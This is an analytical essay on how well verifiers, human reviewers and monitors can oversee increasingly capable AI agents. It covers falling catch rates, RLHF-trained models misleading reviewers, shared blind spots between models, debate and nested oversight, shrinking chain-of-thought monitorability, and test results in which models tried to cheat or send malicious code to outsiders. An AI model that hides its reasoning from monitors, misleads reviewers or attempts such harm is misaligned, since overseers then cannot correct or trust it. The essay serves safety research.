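Let $e$ be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, $a$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $c$ its catch rate. Among the accepted answers, the share that is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)\,a}.$$

The table combines the two catch rates from mathematics with invented figures for accuracy and acceptance.

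| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 90% |
| Right answers accepted | 85% | 97% |
| Wrong answers caught | 68% | 17% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 27% | 8.7% |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 82% | 39% |

The stronger generator is safer to rely on. But someone who knows its accuracy and acceptance rate, and assumes that the verifier still catches 68% of mistakes, would expect only 3.5% of the accepted answers to be wrong. The actual rate is two and a half times that. Someone who kept the old figure of 27% would instead overstate the risk threefold. **The direction of the error therefore depends on which of the old numbers people update.** Developers usually know that a new model scores higher on benchmarks, but are less likely to have measured how well their verifier catches its mistakes.

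Checking also achieves less for the stronger generator, reducing the share of wrong answers only from 10% to 8.7%, compared with a reduction from 50% to 27% for the weaker one. The stronger generator gives one-fifth as many wrong answers, but the number that go undetected falls only by about half, from 16 to about 8 per 100 answers.

When mistakes are rare, the estimate is too low by a factor of roughly the new miss rate divided by the old one, here 83/32, or 2.6. The same drop in catch rate therefore causes a larger underestimate when the verifier was very good to begin with. If its catch rate fell from 99% to 90%, it would still look reliable, but an estimate based on the old rate would be about ten times too low.

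### How much a better verifier helps

The natural remedy is a stronger verifier. In Zhou and colleagues' study, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking solutions across all problems. The relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty.

On hard problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time on average, greater solving ability improved checking only slightly. In mathematics, the average of the catch rate and the acceptance rate levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% of one group of hard problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they were almost equally good at checking.

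Many verifiers work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking, which goes wrong when they can't solve the problem. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own working contained a mistake. Hard problems therefore produce false alarms as well as missed errors. Solving ability is not always enough for good verification, since verifiers that could solve nearly all the easy problems still differed by about 10 percentage points on them. With the strongest generators, GPT-4o improved the final results barely more than Qwen2.5-7B did, because both missed most of the mistakes.

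Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, give more reason for optimism. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier error, and found 58% correct.

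On all but a few problems, each of the three models judged a larger share of steps correctly when checking its own solutions than it had got right when writing them. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may therefore not need to be as capable as the generator it checks.

The comparison does rule out blind approval, because a verifier that accepted every step would agree with the experts only on the correct steps and so score the same as the generator. But a verifier can score well above the generator and still miss many mistakes. If 55% of the steps are right, a verifier that accepts 98% of them and catches 44% of the wrong ones agrees with the experts on about 74% of all steps, even though it misses more than half of the mistakes.

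The paper's two summary scores imply that GPT-5 caught about 79% of the wrong steps across all the solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44% and Llama-3.3-70B about 10%. All three accepted at least 94% of the right steps, so the weaker verifiers failed by approving too many steps. An earlier benchmark, with easier problems and weaker generators, would not have predicted such failures. A specialised 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on that benchmark and 37.3 on this one.

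Verifiers improved when they reasoned for longer. The open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6 on a score that combines the catch rate and the acceptance rate. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain.

For all three verifiers that the researchers examined closely, the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, were the easiest to catch, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 produced a greater number of fully correct solutions. A model's capability is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to how recognisable its errors are.

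### People miss more errors when the signs disappear

Human reviewers also rely on surface signs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write short programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge answers from before and after training, giving the readers three minutes per answer and the students ten.

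The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the programming task, reviewers spent slightly longer on each answer after the training and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

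Training changed how the mistakes looked. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or cited evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence included plausible statistics. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but after training some passed all of the reviewer's tests. The programs were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on those tests. Training had favoured such programs because it rewarded them for passing the two simplest tests for the problem.

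Greater capability can't explain the result, because the models got no better at their tasks. The result is closer to a case of selecting for errors that an estimator misses. But it shows how much human judgement can depend on signs that have little to do with whether an answer is right.

Later work casts doubt on the explanation of how the errors arose. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never received the story at all, so training could reward persuasive arguments but hardly correct ones. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

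Chandna and colleagues retrained the general reward model with the full stories, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was close to chance, but the score still didn't rise at the expense of correctness, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human reviewers.

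The figures in the table still describe what people did with the answers they saw, but are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. Wen and colleagues themselves found that a model trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

### Models increasingly share their mistakes

A verifier that works out its own answer will miss any mistake it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that the overlap between models' mistakes, beyond what chance would produce, grows as the models improve. If their mistakes were independent, shared mistakes would become rare as both models improved.

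Their measure compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$\kappa$ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, but the idea is easier to see with yes-or-no questions. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, then $\kappa$ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

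From this we can calculate how many of the generator's mistakes the verifier shares. If both have accuracy $p$, they are both wrong on a share $(1-p)^2 + \kappa p(1-p)$ of the questions. Dividing by $1-p$, the share that the generator gets wrong, gives

$$\text{miss rate} = (1-p) + \kappa p.$$

With $p$ at 0.9, the verifier misses 10% of the mistakes if the models are independent and 50% if $\kappa$ is 0.44. As accuracy approaches 100%, the miss rate approaches $\kappa$, not zero. Two models with 70% accuracy and a $\kappa$ of 0.2 would have a miss rate of 44%. If their successors reached 90% accuracy but $\kappa$ rose to 0.5, the miss rate would be 55%.

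Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They calculated each model's average similarity to models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. More accurate models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the two models' accuracies were 41% and 51%.

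These results are correlations, and the trend in shared mistakes comes from multiple-choice tests, which leave less room for different errors than free-form work does. Later evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues cite Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), who found that checking works particularly well when the verifier comes from a different model family. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of mistakes in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, as one would expect from shared blind spots. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions rather than its own.

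### Judgements of research quality

Mathematical answers can at least be checked afterwards. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a judgement with no answer key, which is deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark, released in August 2026, keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

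The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of 50%.

With so few pairs, the scores have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so they are weak evidence of which model is best. The labels are also opinions, not results of the research, and before discussion and filtering the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

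*SoundnessBench* (2026) separates the two kinds of error that a single agreement score combines. When Llama-3.3-70B judged research proposals that experts had also assessed, it identified every proposal the experts considered sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. A verifier's leniency therefore depends partly on its prompt, which developers can change.

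Neither benchmark compares proposals by weaker and stronger models, so they can't show that catch rates fall with capability. They do suggest that the catch rate can already be low on work without a checkable answer.

### From wrong answers to harm

Most of this evidence concerns wrong answers, and harm can be easier or harder to recognise than error. Some harmful acts look the same whoever commits them. A command that deletes a production database has the same effect whether a clumsy or a skilled agent runs it, and the blocker in Pong worked on every agent because the catastrophe could be identified from the paddle's position. The results on wrong answers apply better where the harm is itself a hidden mistake, such as a security hole in an otherwise working program or a flawed safety analysis.

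Competence can also make harm easier to see. Reviewers may mistake malicious code for a harmless fragment when it doesn't run, a mistake they are less likely to make with a working version. An estimator trained on failed attempts could still underestimate the risk, because those attempts did no damage.

How hard an error is to catch also depends on whether it was deliberate. The generators in Zhou and colleagues' study were trying to solve the problems, not to get mistakes past a verifier. Deliberate sabotage might be harder to catch, though some evidence suggests otherwise. Wen and colleagues tested a type of detector that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier work had found that such detectors almost perfectly separate a specially trained model's deliberately flawed programs from sound ones, with an AUC of 99.3%. On the unintended errors of Wen and colleagues' own model, the detector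 did little better than chance. A detector that works on one kind of error may therefore fail on the other.

The greatest difference is that Zhou and colleagues could count the missed errors because every problem had a known answer, whereas much of what an agent does has no known answer to check against. In describing its automated alignment researchers, Anthropic cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated research is dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets errors go undetected. The company chose problems where an objective benchmark can show whether a fix works.

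Without an independent check, a falling catch rate can look like an improvement in safety. Suppose a weaker and a stronger agent each cause harm in 1% of their actions, and developers learn only of the cases their monitor catches. If the monitor catches 68% of the weaker agent's harmful actions and 17% of the stronger agent's, the developers would record harm rates of 0.68% and 0.17%. The stronger agent would appear four times as safe. Retraining the monitor on that record would make the problem worse, because every missed case is labelled harmless in it.

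## Whether a weaker overseer can judge a stronger agent

A monitor that misses an error can still improve if somebody later finds the error and corrects the record. On some tasks, no available person or model understands the agent's work well enough to do this. The overseer, the person or model that judges the agent, then has to estimate the risk of work it can't fully follow. An overseer often has more evidence than is assumed in the well-known argument that such estimates cannot be trusted, though parts of that argument are sound.

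### The shared-features argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. An overseer bases its estimate on features that it can compute, such as the commands in a plan, the results of tests and the agent's explanation.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can produce harmful and harmless plans with the same features.
3. The overseer must then give the harmful and the harmless plans the same estimate.
4. That estimate is right only if it equals the share of harmful plans among them, and data from weaker agents don't reveal this share.

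The overseer's risk estimate for a plan $x$ is some function $f(\phi(x))$ of the plan's features $\phi(x)$, so two plans with the same features get the same estimate, however good $f$ is. The risk of a plan that looks clean to the overseer follows from the earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, with harmful plans in place of wrong answers. The table uses invented figures and assumes that 90% of harmless plans look clean.

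| Agent | Plans that are harmful | Harmful plans that look clean | Risk of a clean-looking plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 1% | 5% | 0.056% |
| Stronger | 1% | 80% | 0.89% |
| Stronger and more careful | 0.01% | 80% | 0.0089% |

An overseer that learned from the weaker agent gives every clean-looking plan a 0.056% chance of being harmful. This estimate is 16 times too low for the stronger agent and six times too high for the careful one. A weak overseer can therefore overestimate risk as well as underestimate it, and the weaker agent's record can't establish which error it is making. Even an overseer that couldn't pick out a single harmful plan would be calibrated if it knew what share of the agent's clean-looking plans were harmful.

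The share of harmful plans that look clean also depends on where the plans come from. AISI reported in November 2026 that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the researchers produced the test cases (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*).

### Where the argument comes from

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the practical difficulty the problem of informed oversight. To reward an agent for good work, an overseer needs to know everything the agent knows that is relevant to the work's quality. For example, an agent can copy a story from an obscure book much more easily than an overseer can search every book for the original. To an overseer who hasn't read that book, the copy looks like an original story of the same quality. A cleverer overseer would have the same trouble, so an overseer can lack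 information as well as ability.

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu consider whether the overseer could get that information from the model itself. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's cameras will record if the system carries out a given plan. Some plans let a thief tamper with the cameras, so that the recording still shows a diamond after the thief has taken it. To predict that recording, the network may need to represent the tampering internally. Information that is inside the network but doesn't appear in its output is called latent knowledge.

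The developers then train a "reporter" to read the network's internal state and answer whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. The reporter might translate what the network represents, or it might predict what a person watching the recording would believe. These two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they do equally well in training, but they disagree when the cameras mislead. As with the two worlds that differed only in unseen states, the developers cannot tell which reporter they have by collecting more data of the same kind.

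Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, argued in essays from 2008 onwards that anyone who could predict every move of a chess grandmaster could play as well as the grandmaster, so a weaker player cannot predict every move. By the same reasoning, an overseer cannot list in advance all the plans that a more capable agent might find. AISI's testers, for example, had not foreseen that an agent would use their internet connection against real people.

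### Checking can be easier than producing

A weaker overseer can sometimes compute a feature that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and then it doesn't need to understand how the agent found the answer. Finding the prime factors of a number with hundreds of digits may be impossible in practice, but multiplying two proposed factors takes a fraction of a second. Mathematicians can likewise write a proof in a formal language and have a simple program check each step.

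An overseer can often check a specific claim of danger much more easily than it can confirm that a plan is safe. An agent can show that a program has a security hole by supplying one input that triggers it, and the overseer can run the program on that input. Showing that the program has no security hole means ruling one out for every possible input. A formal proof can do this, but it proves only the property that people have specified, and for most tasks nobody can specify "harmless" completely.

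Experiments with wrong answers give mixed evidence on whether a weaker overseer can judge a stronger agent. As described in the last section, models were better at judging steps in mathematical solutions than at writing them, but on hard problems, getting better at solving improved their checking only slightly.

### Predicting the result without following the moves

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a novice who can't foresee a single move can still be confident that the grandmaster will win. Chess ratings turn this confidence into a number. Under the Elo system, player A's expected score against player B, counting a draw as half a win, is

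$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}},$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are their ratings. If the grandmaster is 800 points ahead, the expected score is 99%. Anyone can calculate this without understanding chess.

The forecast works because the ratings summarise many games that these players have played, and because the rules fix what each player is trying to do. If the higher-rated player wanted to lose, the rating would be no reason to expect a win. An overseer who wants to forecast harm in this way therefore needs to know what the agent is aiming at, or else have a record of that agent's outcomes. Developers can build such a record for common harms, but not for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

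### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

If a strong model already has the relevant knowledge, a weak overseer may only need to point to it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by letting a small language model stand in for the human overseer. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

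$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels, a strong model that scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels has a PGR of 50%. If it copied the weak model's answers exactly, its PGR would be zero.

With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered roughly a quarter of the gap on a typical language task. Changing the training objective so that the strong model could keep its confident answers when they disagreed with the supervisor's labels raised the figure to nearly 80%. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the tested task closest to judging another model's work.

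The experiment shows a way round the shared-features argument. The overseer supplies the labels, but the trained estimator uses the strong model's own features, which may separate plans that look identical to the overseer. However, the estimator may instead learn to reproduce the overseer's mistakes, like the reporter that predicts what a person would believe. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that this could be more likely outside their experiment, because human errors may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors. Their strong models had also been trained on much human text about tasks like those in the test, which may have made the right answers easier to elicit. Such text may not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

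Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures accuracy, not calibration. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's calibration error. The bounds imply that the weak model must also be well calibrated, and that too much training on the weak model's labels makes the strong model overfit to them. The weak overseer's calibration therefore matters even when the strong model is more accurate.

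### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In a debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge learns whether an equally capable opponent could find a flaw in the argument. The opponent's objection may be easy to check even if the judge could never have found the flaw alone.

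Early results were encouraging. Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people to answer questions about a story they could not read, with help from others who had read it. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models as debaters. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. But in both studies the judges lacked a text that the debaters could quote to them. Neither study tested an overseer that has all the text and can't follow it.

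*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, extended the test to a wider set of tasks. Debate again beat consultancy. The researchers considered consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. They wrote that a significant improvement over a judge answering without help would be strong evidence for debate, but they didn't find one. When the models could choose which answer to defend, however, debate was less likely than consultancy to reinforce wrong answers.

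Most people who use AI systems are closer to the judge in a consultancy than in a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It also notes that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Good results in debates are therefore weak evidence of how well someone judges a single agent's report on its own work.

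A theory of when debate should work has to account for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. If the honest debater can't point to the flaw, the judge learns nothing from its silence. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites 2025 work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on the conditions under which debate remains reliable despite such arguments. Those conditions concern what the debaters can find and show, so a guarantee for today's debaters may not extend to debates about harder problems.

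### Oversight success as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly oversight gets worse as the agent becomes more capable than its overseer in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They set up four games in which one model plays the overseer and another tries to defeat it. They played many combinations of models against each other and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent.

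They then compared these ratings with general capability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected three stages. At first, small improvements don't help a model that is too weak to play the game. Its rating in the game then rises linearly with general capability, and finally levels off once there is nothing left to learn. The slope of this rise matters most. If it is steeper for the overseer than for the opponent, equal gains in general capability favour the overseer.

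The researchers used the fitted lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed against an agent 400 points more capable than the overseer. With a gap that size on the Chatbot Arena scale, people would prefer the agent's answers over the overseer's about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from capability | Calculated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
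| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw planted in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The low figures reflect more than the capability gap. In Wargames, more capable opponents did hardly any better than less capable ones, so the 9.4% probably reflects how hard the game is for the overseer, whatever the opponent's capability.

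Backdoor Code complicates the idea that stronger agents produce harm that looks like harmless work. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer. Even the strongest opponents didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 10% is an extrapolation well beyond the games played. The researchers also note that the backdoors were often obvious to people. The game suggests that as models become more capable, they get better at making backdoors work before they get better at hiding them, although all the models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

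The calculated figures already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. If oversight succeeds with probability $p_j$ at step $j$, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

Adding steps to a chain of overseers makes the capability gap at each step smaller, but each added step is another chance to fail. Suppose that every point of general capability adds one Elo point in either role, and that an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 97% of the time, an advantage of 600 points. The overseer would be 400 points behind an agent 1,000 points more capable, and would succeed only 9% of the time. If six equal steps covered the same gap, each overseer would succeed 92.4% of the time, and the whole chain would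 succeed 62% of the time.

In a game that favours neither side, the extra steps lower the overseer's chance of success. An overseer 400 points behind succeeds 9.1% of the time directly but only 5.8% of the time in two steps, because it must win both steps, each with a 24% chance. Nested oversight can therefore help only when the game already favours the overseer.

The calculation also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once it has passed oversight. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, and warn that mistakes at one step could make mistakes at the next more likely. The opponents in their experiments were ordinary models told to play a part, and they may not behave like a model with harmful goals of its own.

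### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer that reads it may be able to tell apart two plans whose commands are identical. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on hard enough tasks the models they discuss have to use this text as working memory, so some of the steps that lead to a harmful action must appear in it. They also warn that this opportunity for oversight is fragile.

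OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, computes a score by multiplying the share of harmful cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero, and one that catches 90% of harmful cases and clears 95% of harmless ones scores 85.5%.

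Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much the reasoning can add. Let $X$ be the request, $Z$ the written reasoning and $Y$ whether the output is harmful. Compare the best possible monitor that sees only the request with the best possible one that also reads the reasoning. The second monitor's accuracy is higher by some amount $\delta$, and

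$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}.$$

The mutual information $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about harm beyond what the request already reveals. If it is zero, reading the reasoning cannot improve accuracy. If it is 0.005 nats, reading the reasoning can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Above 0.5 nats, the bound exceeds 100 points and no longer constrains the improvement.

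Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. They may fail to infer from the reasoning what the model will do, or they may fail to recognise the harm even if they know exactly what it will do. Anwar and colleagues expect the failure to recognise harm to matter more with current models. This is a problem for a weaker overseer because fully legible reasoning doesn't help if the overseer can't tell that the plan is dangerous.

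### Models now write down less of what they work out

Korbak and colleagues' argument holds only while a model needs to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower pretraining perplexity, which means better text prediction, improved models' ability to reason without writing. Some changes in architecture did too.

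Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with unwritten reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

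AISI measured the change with mathematics problems. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take strong contestants about 40 minutes. For models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

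An overseer can no longer assume that work as hard as a 40-minute mathematics problem leaves a written trace. This doesn't mean that Astra plans harmful actions silently, or that a 40-minute step in a harmful plan is as hard as a 40-minute mathematics problem. But a monitor calibrated on earlier models may treat clean reasoning as a sign of low risk. If a larger share of harmful plans now come with clean reasoning, its risk estimate is too low unless harmful plans have also become rarer.

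Other tests also suggest that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI found models' reasoning generally easy to interpret and monitor. But the developer's own documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues add that some weakened faster than they had expected. Harder tasks may add to the problem, since *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found consistently lower monitorability on them.

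Taylor and his colleagues interviewed 25 experts for AISI's *Loss of Oversight*. Afterwards, he gave his personal view that people can usually catch current models deliberately doing something bad. He also thought that methods such as reading a model's internal activity can usually uncover a hidden goal that developers have built into it, provided the model can report the goal itself. He expects both tasks to become harder as capabilities grow.

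Access to the agent's internal activity could replace some of the evidence that its text no longer provides. But people still have to use cases where they know the truth to work out which pattern of activity indicates harm. As with the detector of deliberately flawed programs, success on those cases may not carry over to others.

### Training models to write informative reasoning

How much a model's reasoning reveals is partly a result of training, so developers can also train for it. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its written reasoning helps to predict its output. For each request $x$, the model produces a group of $K = 16$ attempts, each with its own reasoning $z$ and output $o$. The reward for attempt $i$ is based on

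$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x).$$

The first term measures how probable the output is given its own reasoning, and the second measures how probable it is on average given the reasoning from all 16 attempts. If the output has a probability of 80% given its own reasoning and 10% on average, the difference is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. If the reasoning doesn't affect the output, the difference is zero. The calculation doesn't need harm labels or a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

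*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes tests on three models whose reasoning had been made less informative by earlier training, in one case by shortening it. The new training made all three easier to monitor. It also made monitors better at predicting unsafe answers from models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. The researchers had degraded the three models' reasoning on purpose, so the result doesn't show that the method would work as well on a model like Astra, which can solve hard problems without writing anything down.

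The reward also depends on how informative the reasoning is about the output as a whole, rather than about the harm in it. Reasoning that reveals which libraries a program will use might earn a high reward without revealing that the program has a security hole. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning must be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that this is not enough. A summary of a decision the model has already reached can be as informative about the output as the working that led to it, and may leave out why the plan is dangerous.

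## Tests can understate what a model is able to do

An overseer that can't rule out harmful intent may still judge the risk to be low because the model isn't able to cause the harm. That judgment depends on tests of ability, and a model can often do more than a test shows.

### Attempts and success

A model causes deliberate harm only if it makes an attempt and the attempt succeeds. For a single task,

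$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

If a model attempts harm in 1% of tasks and 0.1% of its attempts succeed, the risk is 1 in 100,000 per task. If its successor is just as likely to try but succeeds half the time, the risk is 1 in 200. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% to more than 99%. The original estimate was correct for the first model, but it doesn't apply to the successor because it depended on almost every attempt failing.

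Developers have a practical reason to rely on low ability, because a low attempt rate takes many tests to establish. If a model makes no attempt in 300 tests, its true attempt rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. To show a risk below 1 in 100,000 from attempts alone, developers would need about 300,000 tests without an attempt. If they already know that at most one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 300 such tests are enough.

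The attempt rate can also change with ability. UK AISI recorded how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests and found that every model did so at times, with no clear trend as capability rose. It concluded that both training and capability shape this behaviour. A later experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues points to a closer connection between capability and the attempt rate. They gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders unconnected to the task.

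| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
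| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through Sol to Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical barriers may partly explain this. In one run, Mythos 5 abandoned a plan because it couldn't get an email account or pass the checks for new users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model that stops only because it is stuck will make more attempts once it is skilled enough to continue. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% is therefore weak evidence about how a more able model with the same disposition would behave.

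Suppose a model is willing to cause harm in 10% of tasks but finds a workable route in only a tenth of those. Testers will record an attempt rate of 1%. If its successor is equally willing, always finds a route and succeeds half the time, it will cause harm in 5% of tasks. A forecast that updated the success rate but kept the attempt rate at 1% would give 0.5%, which is ten times too low.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

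If a model completes a task in a test, it can do that task, provided it didn't cheat or already have the answer. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or training to get a model to perform as well as it can.

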